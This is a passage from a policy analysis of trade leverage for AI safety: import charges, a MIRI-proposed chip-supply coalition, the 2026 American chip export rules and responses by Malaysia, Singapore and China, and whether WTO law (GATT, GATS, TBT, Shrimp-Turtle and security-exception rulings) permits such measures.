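A penalty works only if joining reliably ends it. Suppose outsiders face a penalty of 10, but a government sees a 40% chance that it would face the same penalty after joining. Joining would then reduce its expected penalty by only 6, less than the 7 it would give up. If the government also expects to lose 10 in strategic advantage to a rival because of its rule, as in the earlier example, the penalty has to exceed 17 even if joining is certain to end it.

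### Leverage over what a state sells

The EU has more bargaining power than any other importer of frontier AI. It produces roughly a sixth of the world's output. By its own figures, it bought €427 billion of services from the United States in 2023 and sold it €319 billion. *Tariffs by Another Name*, a Tax Foundation paper by Cole, reports that services have risen to 36% of all American exports. Washington therefore has good reason to care about access to foreign customers.

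These figures include consulting, finance, software and much else. Official trade statistics do not list AI services separately, and a European company may pay an American developer through a subsidiary in Ireland. The EU's share of world output is therefore only a rough guide to what a developer would lose by leaving.

A sixth of its sales would be a lot for a developer to give up to avoid some testing, but pressure on a developer isn't necessarily pressure on its government. If the EU admits any model that passes its tests, an American developer can sell there without any change in American law. The EU gets safer products, and the US government can regulate as lightly as before. Only a condition that depends on the home state's laws, like the certificates that Trager and colleagues propose, puts pressure on the government itself.

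Excluding a model can also hurt its buyers more than its seller. Suppose a European firm pays €20 a month for a model that saves it €60 of staff time, and the developer makes €8 in profit. If the model is excluded, the firm loses €40 a month and the developer loses €8. If the firm can buy another model that saves it €50 for the same price, the firm loses only €10.

Europe's position therefore depends on what substitutes are available. If one careless American developer left and the others stayed, most customers would switch easily. If every American developer left, customers would have to use European models, such as those from France's Mistral, or Chinese ones. A law office might hardly notice the difference, but a team defending a hospital's network against attackers who still had the best models would notice it much more. Some substitutes would also be open-weight models, whose users can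 remove the safeguards, so Europe could end up less safe than before.

The American order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 showed that Washington can cut off foreign users overnight, but the interruption was too short to show what effects a long one would have. Europe could probably cope with losing one developer's models, but if Washington ordered all American developers to withdraw, Europe would probably look for a compromise first.

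Other importers have less leverage individually, but some could act together. Japan, India, Britain, Canada and South Korea have a combined economy nearly as large as the EU's, and with the EU they produce nearly a third of the world's output. A developer could not easily ignore such a group, but its members would have to agree on a standard and keep to it when Washington offered one of them better terms for leaving.

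#### What import measures miss

Import measures do not apply to AI that a state uses at home. Suppose a lax state's developers produce AI services worth 100 a year. Domestic customers buy 55, the armed forces take 10, the developers use 15 in their own research, and foreigners buy 20, including 12 bought by the club. A 25% charge on the club's imports would cost the state at most 3. Nordhaus rejected a charge on the carbon in imports for a similar reason.

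The charge would not cover some of the most worrying uses of AI. A state racing for military advantage does not intend to sell the systems it builds for that purpose, and a developer that uses AI to build better AI may use its strongest model only internally. The EU would also find it awkward to demand restraint from foreign armies, since its own AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

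A complete import ban would increase the loss, but to no more than the profit on those 12 units. It would have almost no effect on a developer that gives its models away, or on a government that subsidises its developers for strategic reasons.

### Leverage over what a state needs to buy

Civilian, military and internal uses of AI all need chips, so a coalition that controlled the chip supply could affect activities that an import charge would miss. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team argues that such a coalition would not need to include every country. The team wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because it believes that building it with present methods would lead to human extinction. That goal is much more demanding than the safety rules in most proposals for border measures, but the team's argument about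 coalitions could apply to either.

Making advanced chips depends on a small number of companies. They include the American chip designers, TSMC, the three Korean and American companies that dominate high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the smallest circuits. The group argues that if the United States, China and their close allies joined, no outsider could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

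The coalition would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. The chips outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would gather their own chips in monitored data centres, partly so that outsiders could not rent them. They would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world.

States that joined would get supervised computing power for beneficial uses, and poorer members would also get technical help and have part of the costs covered. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials. If one of them moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling hardware. A member that tried to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters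 and would still face these measures if it resumed the race.

#### Objections to the coalition argument

The MIRI group lists many of the difficulties itself. The coalition would have to monitor every outsider, which is expensive when it is new and has few members to share the work. Members might secretly move research abroad. A few experts who emigrated could advance an outsider's programme considerably. Companies outside the coalition could undercut those inside, which would then have a reason to lobby against membership. In response, the group proposes shared intelligence, inspections at 24 hours' notice, protection for whistleblowers, paid work in safer fields for former AI researchers, and the import bans.

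Better training methods are harder to control than chips. Suppose outsiders have 1% of the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, and better methods halve the requirement every year. They would have enough in just under seven years without obtaining another chip. The group agrees that such progress could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but expects that this would take many years for a state with little compute. The group's plan would let officials lower the compute limits at once if the danger grew.

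The largest difficulty is that both the United States and China have to join at the start. They are the two states most worried about losing to each other, and a coalition missing either one would get much less power from the chip supply. The argument therefore explains how a coalition could deal with other states once these two had agreed, but not how trade pressure could make them agree.

The group's historical examples are also mixed. It cites Iran, whose nuclear programme other states repeatedly sabotaged, and North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions that made it poorer. Since the group thinks a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, one such failure would defeat the purpose. A coalition that aimed only to reduce ordinary accidents and misuse could tolerate a few determined outsiders.

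*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty behind this argument, advises governments to prepare now by finding out where chips and data centres are, mapping smuggling routes and keeping chipmaking within a small group of countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats the American export controls of October 2022 as the start of a non-proliferation regime, to which states could later add a safety condition. The American measures of 2026 have no such condition, but they are the best evidence so far of how governments respond when another country restricts their access to chips.

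### What the American chip measures were for

In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its controls on chip exports to China. It had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar or weaker chips there, but it now considers them case by case, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026). Its stated aim was to put national security first without blocking lower-risk sales. Exporters must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer and that the computing power sent to China is less than half of what American customers receive. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, but only to confirm their technical specifications.

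A day later, President Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips, also on national security grounds. It exempts chips for large American data centres and for research, startups and repairs in the United States. The Mondaq briefing connects the tariff to Trump's earlier statement that 25% of H200 sales to China would be "paid to" the United States. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers would come to America for the required test and incur the tariff on arrival. In practice the tariff is a fee for permission to buy, and Chinese developers can't reduce it by making safer models.

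The government tightened controls in November. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers them, said its new rule would stop companies from avoiding restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. That is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule as a way to protect America's lead in AI.

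The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that the chips will be diverted to China. When deciding on licences, BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). As with the certification of states, a government can improve its companies' chances of getting licences by changing its own policy. But the relevant policy concerns who gets the chips, so a country with no AI safety law could qualify.

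On 20 November Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He said China would otherwise "take all of them", according to Gulf News. He gave no details and had not yet told his officials, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. He was also urging American communities to accept data centres, which had become unpopular in the midterm elections. Such a tax would discourage companies from moving investment abroad, which is one form of leakage, but it would apply equally whether they moved to escape safety rules or to get cheap electricity.

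### How Malaysia, Singapore and China responded

Malaysia gave way quickly. Nine days after the United States released the rule, Malaysia's second finance minister said "We will comply" and that his government was tightening its controls, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia also promised to tell data centres not to serve firms the United States had blacklisted. Its trade minister had already said data centres would have to disclose the chips they imported and the power they used.

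Singapore conceded less. Its government said it does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws, according to a statement quoted in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks, but said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore had already begun investigating several companies in February 2025 and hosted an American inspection that June. The rule may therefore have strengthened cooperation that already existed.

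These responses are evidence that controlling supply can influence a government. Malaysia had a lot to lose. Data centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion of investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. In the worst case estimated by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, the curbs would lower the country's growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. The United States was asking Malaysia only to police somebody else's chips better, which is a small burden. A demand to slow down a national AI industry would meet more resistance.

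Congress may put similar pressure on richer allies. Under the MATCH Act, which a House committee passed in 2026, allies would have to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, or the United States would extend its own controls to their companies, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026). The penalty is meant to change what other governments do, though again for security rather than AI safety.

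#### Evasion

Chinese companies had been getting around the older controls by smuggling chips and by renting them abroad. Renting was not clearly illegal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had once advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller shipped nothing to the customer. An adviser to AI companies told CNA that most reported cases in the past two years went through Southeast Asia (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*).

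Officials also struggle to find out where chips go. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22% of its chip revenue to Singapore, but companies there used only 1% of the chips. Most of the others never entered the country, so customs officers in Singapore could not have inspected them.

The November rule makes large-scale renting harder, but probably not small-scale renting. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider keeping customers from restricted countries on separate computers. Several unconnected data centres could therefore each rent out slightly less than the limit. That would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips must work together, but much less so for running a finished one.

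Projects could also move to countries that the rule treats more leniently. Bank analysts cited in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* estimate that the five licensed countries have only 7% to 9% of the world's operating data centre capacity. They expect some investment to shift to places with fewer regulatory hurdles. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, much as the EU adds products to CBAM, and it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, but it would be acting after the chips had moved.

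#### Substitution

A state that can't buy chips can try to make them. When the November rule came out, shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 7%, while Alibaba's fell 5%. These one-day moves reflect investors' expectations and don't show how much SMIC can produce. The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026) quotes Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint, who expects a severe shortage of computing power for Chinese companies in the short term and a "massive long-term catalyst for decoupling".

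Others think China is far from replacing American chips. In Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the alternative to an American AI chip was "no AI chips". One firm estimated that Nvidia had 81% of data centre chip revenue. The MIRI group also describes China's progress as slow.

Both views could be right at different times. Chip controls work best soon after a government imposes them, and each year they last gives the target more reason and time to build its own industry. A coalition that wants a safety law in return for chips would do best to ask early. The United States has so far used its leverage to stay ahead of China and has not offered Beijing chips in exchange for safety rules.

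Frequent changes of policy also weaken the pressure. After Washington abandoned the Biden administration's country tiers, it promised a replacement and then, in March 2026, withdrew one. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, told Tom's Hardware that he had "no idea what their objective is". A foreign government that doesn't know the objective either can't tell what it would have to do to keep its supply, so it has less reason to do anything. The November rule at least names some criteria. But because it was released just before Trump met Xi, one market analyst called it a "fresh bargaining chip". If so, Washington might drop it for reasons unrelated to anyone's compliance.

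### Retaliation

The United States often responds to foreign digital taxes and rules with trade threats. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. But the United States does not always insist on repeal. Britain kept its own digital tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States that year.

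Brazil has so far resisted American trade pressure. American officials put 25% tariffs on some Brazilian goods in July 2026, and several rounds of talks ended without agreement, according to Report.az's *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners* (2026). In November they proposed further duties on aircraft and sugar. The Braumiller Group's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs May Affect 15 Economies* (2026) lists digital trade as one of several complaints, along with payment systems, corruption, ethanol and deforestation. The dispute therefore cannot show how Brazil would respond to pressure over digital rules alone.

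Broader tariffs have had some success. More than 20 trading partners agreed to open their markets or strike deals after the American tariffs of April 2025, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). This supports the premise that a large market can change other countries' policies. But the United States, which has the most power to apply such pressure, has used it partly against foreign digital regulation, and its president opposes international rules for AI.

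The possible scale of retaliation is a serious problem for Europe. In November 2026 the USTR (2026), the office that runs American trade policy, proposed new tariffs on 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. The EU would face up to 15%, or 20% if American officials judged that it had not kept its commitments, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year, so the extra five percentage points would come to €25 billion if they applied to all of them. If American developers sold €20 billion of AI services in Europe and all paid the 3% charge from the earlier example, the EU would collect €600 million, about a fortieth as much.

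Threatening a penalty can be worthwhile even if the outsider would retaliate. In the five-state example, each of the four members gains 9.25 if the last outsider joins. Suppose that for as long as the outsider refuses, each member loses 0.5 in trade from the penalty and another 1 from retaliation. The threat is then worthwhile if the chance that the outsider gives in is above 14%. If the outsider is powerful enough that its retaliation would take 6 from each member, the chance has to be above 41%. A club could therefore sensibly threaten a middle-sized economy but decide not to threaten the United States.

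Retaliation also hurts the country that carries it out. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, wants Washington to classify the EU's AI Act as a trade barrier but advises against answering with tariffs, because American consumers and companies would pay for them. Importing countries can reduce the risk of retaliation by acting together, by charging foreign developers no more than their own developers pay, and by exempting foreign developers that meet the standard. None of these steps would satisfy a government that objected to the regulation itself.

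### The burden on poorer countries

A uniform penalty is hardest on the states with the least to gain from regulating. In the five-state example, each state bore a fifth of the harm. A state that bore only 5% would gain 2 from its own rule instead of 8, so it would join only if the penalty exceeded 13 rather than 7. Many poor countries also have no frontier developers to regulate, so penalising those countries would reduce trade without making any frontier model safer.

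They could suffer even if nobody penalised them directly. If members admitted only certified AI, developers would pass on some of the testing cost, and poor customers can least afford higher prices. The cost might also exclude new developers. Tests costing €15 million would take 0.15% of revenue at a company with sales of €10 billion, but 75% at one with sales of €20 million.

The American rule has had similar effects in Southeast Asia. It exempts companies with American headquarters if they report their shipments. Matthias Hendrichs, the adviser quoted by CNA, expects more trouble for telecommunications firms, research institutes and governments that want to own their chips than for those that rent from American cloud companies. The easiest way for a country to keep its access to compute is therefore to depend more on American firms.

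Instead of using trade pressure, members could pay poorer states to join. In the main example, if the fifth state regulates, it loses 7 and the other four gain 9.25 each. The four could cover that loss by paying 1.75 each, which would still leave each of them 7.5 ahead without a trade war. The Montreal Protocol's fund worked on this principle, and the MIRI group proposes sharing costs for the same reason. However, states that would have joined anyway may refuse until somebody pays them. Limiting payments to countries below a certain income would reduce that problem.

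A club could also ask less of countries without frontier developers. These countries might agree to report large data centres and not to host developers fleeing the rules. This would protect against leakage, and they could afford it because they wouldn't need to build a full regulatory agency. The club could also exempt developers of less capable models from the tests, wherever they were based. The exemption should depend on what a model can do rather than the size of its developer, since a small company could build a dangerous model.

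### The charge of protectionism

Governments may use safety as an excuse to protect domestic companies. ICLE makes this accusation against several EU laws. It objects that the AI Act bases its fines on worldwide turnover, uses vague standards and reaches beyond Europe's borders. It also puts the direct cost of the AI Act and two other EU digital laws at more than $100 million a year each for major American technology firms. $100 million is half a percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

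The AI Act affects American companies most, but a law against dangerous models will always affect the countries that build the most capable ones. A European developer with the same turnover would face the same maximum fine. A better test of protectionism is whether a foreign company can qualify by changing its conduct, as it can under the AI Act. A draft European cybersecurity scheme that ICLE also criticises would fail this test, because it would require providers to have European headquarters and owners.

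The American chip rule does badly on this test. A Malaysian data centre with excellent security needs a licence that an American-owned one next door does not, and some analysts expect large American cloud companies to benefit. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" because of where they are based, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These distinctions give foreign companies little reason to become more careful, though a government might defend them as necessary for national security.

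Cole raises a related objection to digital services taxes, which he calls quasi-tariffs. Each country may gain by taxing foreign companies more heavily than its own, but the gain disappears when other countries do the same. He does not object to taxes such as value added tax, which is also based on where the customer is but treats domestic and foreign sellers alike and gives credit for tax already paid at earlier stages.

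A safety charge could meet most of this objection if it matched what domestic developers spend and gave similar credits. Suppose a careless developer sells €100 of model use to a software company, which uses it in a service sold for €150. If both sales carried a 3% charge, the total would be €7.50, or 5% of the final price. Crediting the €3 already paid would reduce the total to €4.50, or 3%. These safeguards would make the charge fairer but weaker as a penalty.

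## Whether trade law permits such measures

A charge that matches what domestic developers pay is easier to defend in trade law than a penalty, but neither is clearly lawful. If another government complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel would decide which agreement covers the product, then whether the measure breaks its rules, and then whether an exception excuses it. No panel has yet judged a measure meant to make AI safer. In their legal appendix, Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all, because WTO members have no specific agreement on it. They assume that it does, since WTO judges have applied old commitments to new technology before.

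### Goods, services and downloaded weights

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. A chip is a good, and so is a robot with a model inside it. A model that people use over the internet is probably a service, because the customer pays for answers and never receives the model. Downloaded weights are harder to classify. Software on a disk is a good, but WTO members have never settled whether downloaded software is too. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) traces the question to a work programme that members began in 1998.

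| Product | Agreement | Limit on tariffs | Duty not to favour domestic products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or robot | GATT | The maximum rate each member has promised | Applies to all goods |
| Model used online | Probably GATS | No promised maximum | Applies only to services a member has listed |
| Downloaded weights | Disputed | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

The largest economies have promised not to charge tariffs on most chips. The 25% tariff that the United States imposed on some chips in January 2026 is therefore lawful only if an exception applies.

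Under the GATS, a member must treat all other members equally in every service sector, apart from any exemptions it has listed. It must open a sector to foreign suppliers and treat them as well as its own only if it included that sector in its list of commitments. The EU and the United States both listed computer services, including data processing, with few limits on supply from abroad. A panel might well decide that running a customer's text through a model is data processing. Many developing countries made few commitments on services supplied from abroad, so they are freer to tax or exclude foreign AI as long as they treat every foreign country alike.

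A government may also have promised more than it realises. In the 1990s the United States promised to open its market for "other recreational services". Antigua later complained that American laws kept out its online casinos, and in 2005 the WTO's judges agreed that the phrase included gambling, although American negotiators said they had never intended to include it. In a 2009 case that Trager and colleagues cite, the judges held that China's promise about distributing sound recordings covered music sold over the internet.

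### The lapsed ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions

Until March 2026, WTO members also had a joint promise not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". They first made it in 1998 and regularly renewed it, but they never agreed what it covered. India and South Africa argued that it covered only the signal, so a government could still charge duty on the film or program the signal carried. The EU, Japan and others said it covered the content too. Indonesia created a customs category for downloaded software in 2018 but kept the duty at zero.

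The promise lapsed at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. According to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had agreed to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. Jose adds that the two countries wanted the usual two-year extension. Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council still made no decision in October, McLoone (2026) reported in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

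The lapse removes a political obstacle more than a legal one, because no member could have enforced the promise through the WTO's dispute system. Governments would still have to work out what a download is worth, which country it comes from and when it crosses the border.

Smaller groups of countries have since made their own promises. Sixty-seven WTO members are putting into effect an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that permanently bans such duties among its parties, and 23 members made a similar promise to one another from 8 May 2026. Both groups use the broad reading. The larger agreement is not yet part of WTO law because some members are blocking its recognition. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States disputed the Director-General's authority to act as the agreement's depositary, while the EU defended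 her. The United States has also obtained permanent promises in several bilateral deals, partly by threatening tariffs on other goods.

Some of these newer promises lack the exceptions found in the main WTO agreements, so a country that signed one may have given up its best defence for an AI duty. The promises concern customs duties, so the country could avoid this problem by collecting the charge as a sales tax on all developers, domestic and foreign.

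### When two AI products are "like"

The most-favoured-nation rule and national treatment both protect only "like" products. To decide whether products are alike, WTO judges compare their physical properties, their uses, what buyers think of them and how customs officers classify them. A difference in production methods has usually not been enough to make products unlike. In 1991 a panel reviewing an American ban on Mexican tuna, imposed because Mexican boats killed too many dolphins, reasoned that the fishing method did not affect the tuna as a product. Governments never adopted that report, and lawyers still argue about whether production methods should count.

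Trade law treats a danger in the product itself differently. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the judges held in 2001 that the cancer risk helped distinguish asbestos from its substitutes, and they upheld the ban.

If two foreign models refuse the same dangerous requests but only one developer paid for outside tests, a panel would probably treat the models as like products, because the testing made no difference to the products themselves. A model that helps its user design a pathogen is easier to distinguish from one that refuses. A measure is therefore easier to defend under trade law if it is based on what a model does rather than on what its developer spent.

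A rule can violate national treatment without mentioning nationality, because judges also look at its effect on competition. In a complaint about the EU AI Act, the United States could therefore point out that most developers above the Act's compute threshold are foreign.

For services, a government may also be able to distinguish between suppliers. Argentina once put extra burdens on financial services from countries it listed as not sharing tax information. Panama complained and won before a panel, but in 2016 the appeal judges overturned the result because the panel had found the services alike without properly comparing them. The judges did not hold that such lists are generally lawful, but the case is probably the closest precedent for a list of states without adequate AI oversight.

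### Why a safety rule is hard to adjust at the border

GATT lets a government collect a charge on an imported good if the charge is equivalent to an internal tax on the like domestic product, or on a material used to make the good. In 1970 a group of GATT members agreed that governments could adjust sales taxes and excise duties in this way, but not income or payroll taxes. They could not agree about taxes on things producers use up, such as energy. In 1987 a GATT panel allowed the United States to tax imported chemicals according to the taxed raw materials used to make them, because American producers paid the same tax on those materials.

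Compute is more like the energy used to make a product than the raw materials in it. A robot's maker may have used a lot of compute to train the model inside, but none of that compute is in the robot. A border charge on the robot for training compute would therefore fall into the category that governments could not agree on in 1970, even if domestic developers paid an identical tax.

A safety rule is even harder to adjust for at the border, because a panel would compare the tax on foreign developers with the tax on domestic ones. In the earlier example, domestic developers spent 3% of their revenue on required safety measures, and careless foreign developers paid a 3% charge. The burdens are economically equal, but legally the foreign developers pay a 3% tax and the domestic developers pay none.

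A government could instead write one law that charges any developer, domestic or foreign, 3% for skipping the measures. Domestic developers would rarely owe anything, since the safety rule already binds them, but they would face the same charge as foreign developers. This would help most with online models, because the GATS has no separate rules on border tax adjustment, and the only question under it is whether foreign suppliers of a listed service fare worse. A complaining government could still object that, in practice, only foreign developers pay.

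Export rebates raise a similar difficulty. WTO rules let a government refund a product tax when the product leaves the country, but they treat a refund of testing costs on exported goods as a forbidden export subsidy. That ban does not cover services.

### The rules on technical regulations

The WTO's separate Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers compulsory standards for goods. Governments may set such standards to protect national security, keep products safe or prevent deception, among other aims, as long as the standards restrict trade no more than necessary. Governments should base them on international standards where suitable ones exist. Trager and colleagues argue that the agreement would permit their measures, and that the organisation they propose could write the international standards.

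That argument works for a robot but not for a model used online, because the TBT agreement does not apply to services. The new organisation would also have to be open to every WTO member. In 2012, in a later dispute about tuna labels, the appeal judges held that a body that admits new countries only by invitation does not set international standards in this sense. A small club of allies that certified its own members would have the same problem.

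Under the GATS, a member may recognise another country's licences or certificates, but it must give other members a fair opportunity to show that theirs are as good. States could satisfy this rule if the AI organisation assessed any country that applied against published criteria.

### What the exceptions require

A discriminatory measure can still be lawful if it serves one of the purposes listed in GATT or the GATS. The government must also not apply it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, or that disguises protectionism. Governments often meet the first condition but fail the second.

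Both agreements allow measures necessary to protect public morals. WTO judges give governments considerable freedom to say what their public finds immoral. In 2014 they accepted that Europeans' objections to cruel hunting could justify an EU ban on seal products. The EU still lost, because its exemption for Inuit hunters favoured Greenland over Canada. The morals exception would suit a ban on apps that generate fake nude pictures of real people. It fits rules about pandemics or loss of control less well, because those rules concern danger rather than morals.

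The exception for human life and health fits those risks better. To decide whether a measure is "necessary", judges consider how important the interest is, how much the measure contributes to protecting it and how far it restricts trade. They also ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI safety to qualify easily as an important interest. They say that the measure's contribution and the available alternatives would depend on its design, but that controls based on international standards would probably pass if they reduced the risk effectively.

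The contribution may be harder to prove than this suggests. France could point to decades of deaths from asbestos, but nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes. The asbestos ruling helps a little, because it let governments choose their own level of protection and rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A government defending an AI measure would still need evidence that excluding a particular model made an attack or accident less likely, and it might have none if anyone can download an equally dangerous model.

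GATT also allows measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. WTO judges have applied this exception to sea turtles and clean air, and it might cover a charge on data centres' emissions. It does not concern the safety of AI models, and the GATS has no equivalent exception.

#### The Shrimp-Turtle rulings

The most useful precedent for AI certification is a dispute over shrimp imports. Fishing nets were drowning sea turtles, so the United States required its own boats to fit their nets with escape hatches. It then banned shrimp from any country it had not certified as having a comparable programme. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained about the ban.

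In 1998 the appeal judges accepted that turtles are an exhaustible resource and that the law served to conserve them, but they objected to how officials had applied it. The United States insisted that other countries adopt essentially its own programme and ignored their differing conditions. It refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used an escape hatch for turtles. It negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others, and gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt but the complainants only four months. Countries that failed certification received no formal explanation and had no way to appeal.

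The United States kept the law but applied it differently. Officials agreed to accept different but comparably effective programmes, and they opened negotiations with the Asian countries. When Malaysia complained again, the judges ruled in 2001 that the ban was now justified. The United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement before acting.

#### The security exception and the Russia transit panel

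GATT, the GATS and the WTO agreement on intellectual property also let a state take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Trager and colleagues quote this phrase but do not discuss the limits that follow it. The action must concern nuclear materials, arms or supplies for armed forces, or come during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

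The United States has long maintained that each government may judge for itself whether its security justifies a trade restriction. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. It held that panels can decide whether an emergency exists, and defined one as armed conflict, a heightened crisis or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic differences do not qualify. Once there is an emergency, the state decides what is necessary, provided it acts in good faith and the measure has some plausible connection to the danger. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

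In two later rulings, both in 2022, panels decided against the United States, finding that a worldwide surplus of steel was not an emergency and that American tension with China over Hong Kong was not grave enough to be one. A general fear that careless AI development will someday cause a disaster would be hard to fit into this exception unless it had already produced a crisis between states.

### Applying the tests to three AI measures

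A *compute charge* is most likely to survive a trade challenge if domestic developers pay it on the same terms. For a model sold online, the government might then not need to invoke an exception to trade rules. If only foreigners pay, the government has to show that the charge protects life or health. That would be hard to show for a flat charge, because it can cost a careful developer more than a careless one. The complaining state would also suggest a less restrictive alternative, such as testing the models. A rate that depends on test results would be easier to defend.

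An *import ban on uncertified states* resembles the American shrimp ban. The proposal by Trager and colleagues avoids several of the objections raised in that case, because an international body would assess countries by common standards and offer help to small ones. But it would still shut out a careful developer whose government has failed certification, just as the United States refused shrimp caught in nets with escape hatches. Allowing such developers to qualify individually would make the ban easier to defend legally, but would also remove much of the pressure on their governments.

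Other parts of the proposal add to the legal risk. A ban on cars that engineers designed with uncertified AI restricts far more trade than a ban on the AI service, and it contributes little to safety if the finished cars are sound. Under the enforcement rule, members would also refuse AI from a state that buys from uncertified suppliers, even if its own developers are careful. A panel might find the link between those imports and any danger too weak to justify refusing them. Members also could not exempt an ally for diplomatic reasons. Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres had a sound health purpose, but Brazil lost a case over it in 2007, partly because it exempted its partners in a regional trade bloc.

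A *chip export ban* breaks GATT's rule against banning exports, and it breaks the most-favoured-nation rule if some countries can still buy. The exporting state would have to rely on an exception, most likely security. It could argue that the chips supply a foreign army, directly or indirectly, which is plausible if the buyer is a military laboratory but less so if it is a company that sells AI shopping assistants. It could also claim an emergency, but it would have to convince a panel that its relations with the buyer's government were bad enough to count as one.

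China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to judge national security. The United States later weakened its case by allowing some chip sales to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A panel might doubt that sales threaten essential security if the government permits them for a share of the proceeds. An export ban based on AI safety would need a different defence, probably the exception for protecting life and health, and the exporting country would have to apply comparable safeguards to the use of chips at home.

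### The arguments over CBAM and climate clubs

The EU designed CBAM to resemble a domestic charge as closely as possible, but lawyers disagree about whether it is lawful. Emissions allowances may not count as a tax on a product, in which case the EU cannot rely on the rule for border tax adjustments. Crediting foreign carbon prices also means that importers pay different charges on identical steel depending on where it comes from, which may break the most-favoured-nation rule. If so, the EU would need to rely on the exceptions for health or natural resources.

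Russia filed a complaint in May 2025 against CBAM and the free allowances that European producers still receive. It has not produced a ruling.

The Shrimp-Turtle rulings suggest another weakness in CBAM, which gives credit for a carbon price but not for other policies that cut emissions just as well. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, which Tarr wrote with the trade lawyer Petros Mavroidis, gives the example of Bhutan, which has net-zero emissions but no carbon price. Penalising Bhutan's exports for the lack of a carbon price would make little sense.

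Mavroidis and Tarr let members of their climate club reach net zero by any lawful policy. They rely on trade law's exceptions for health and for natural resources, and cite a report on Indonesian palm oil in which a WTO panel accepted that limiting greenhouse gases helps conserve an exhaustible resource. The natural resources exception requires a government to restrict its own producers too, which club members would do. Mavroidis and Tarr reject Nordhaus's plan to amend WTO law because the only two amendments members have ever passed took about twenty years to become law.

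The climate club's proponents admit that it raises unsettled legal questions, although they expect a panel to uphold it. The most doubtful element is a surcharge of up to 10% on nearly all imports from non-members, including goods that cause almost no emissions. The proponents answer that discrimination is justifiable if it is reasonably related to the policy's aim, and that pressure on non-members serves the aim of net zero. By the same reasoning, a government could restrict any import to change any foreign policy that affects the climate, and a panel may not accept that.

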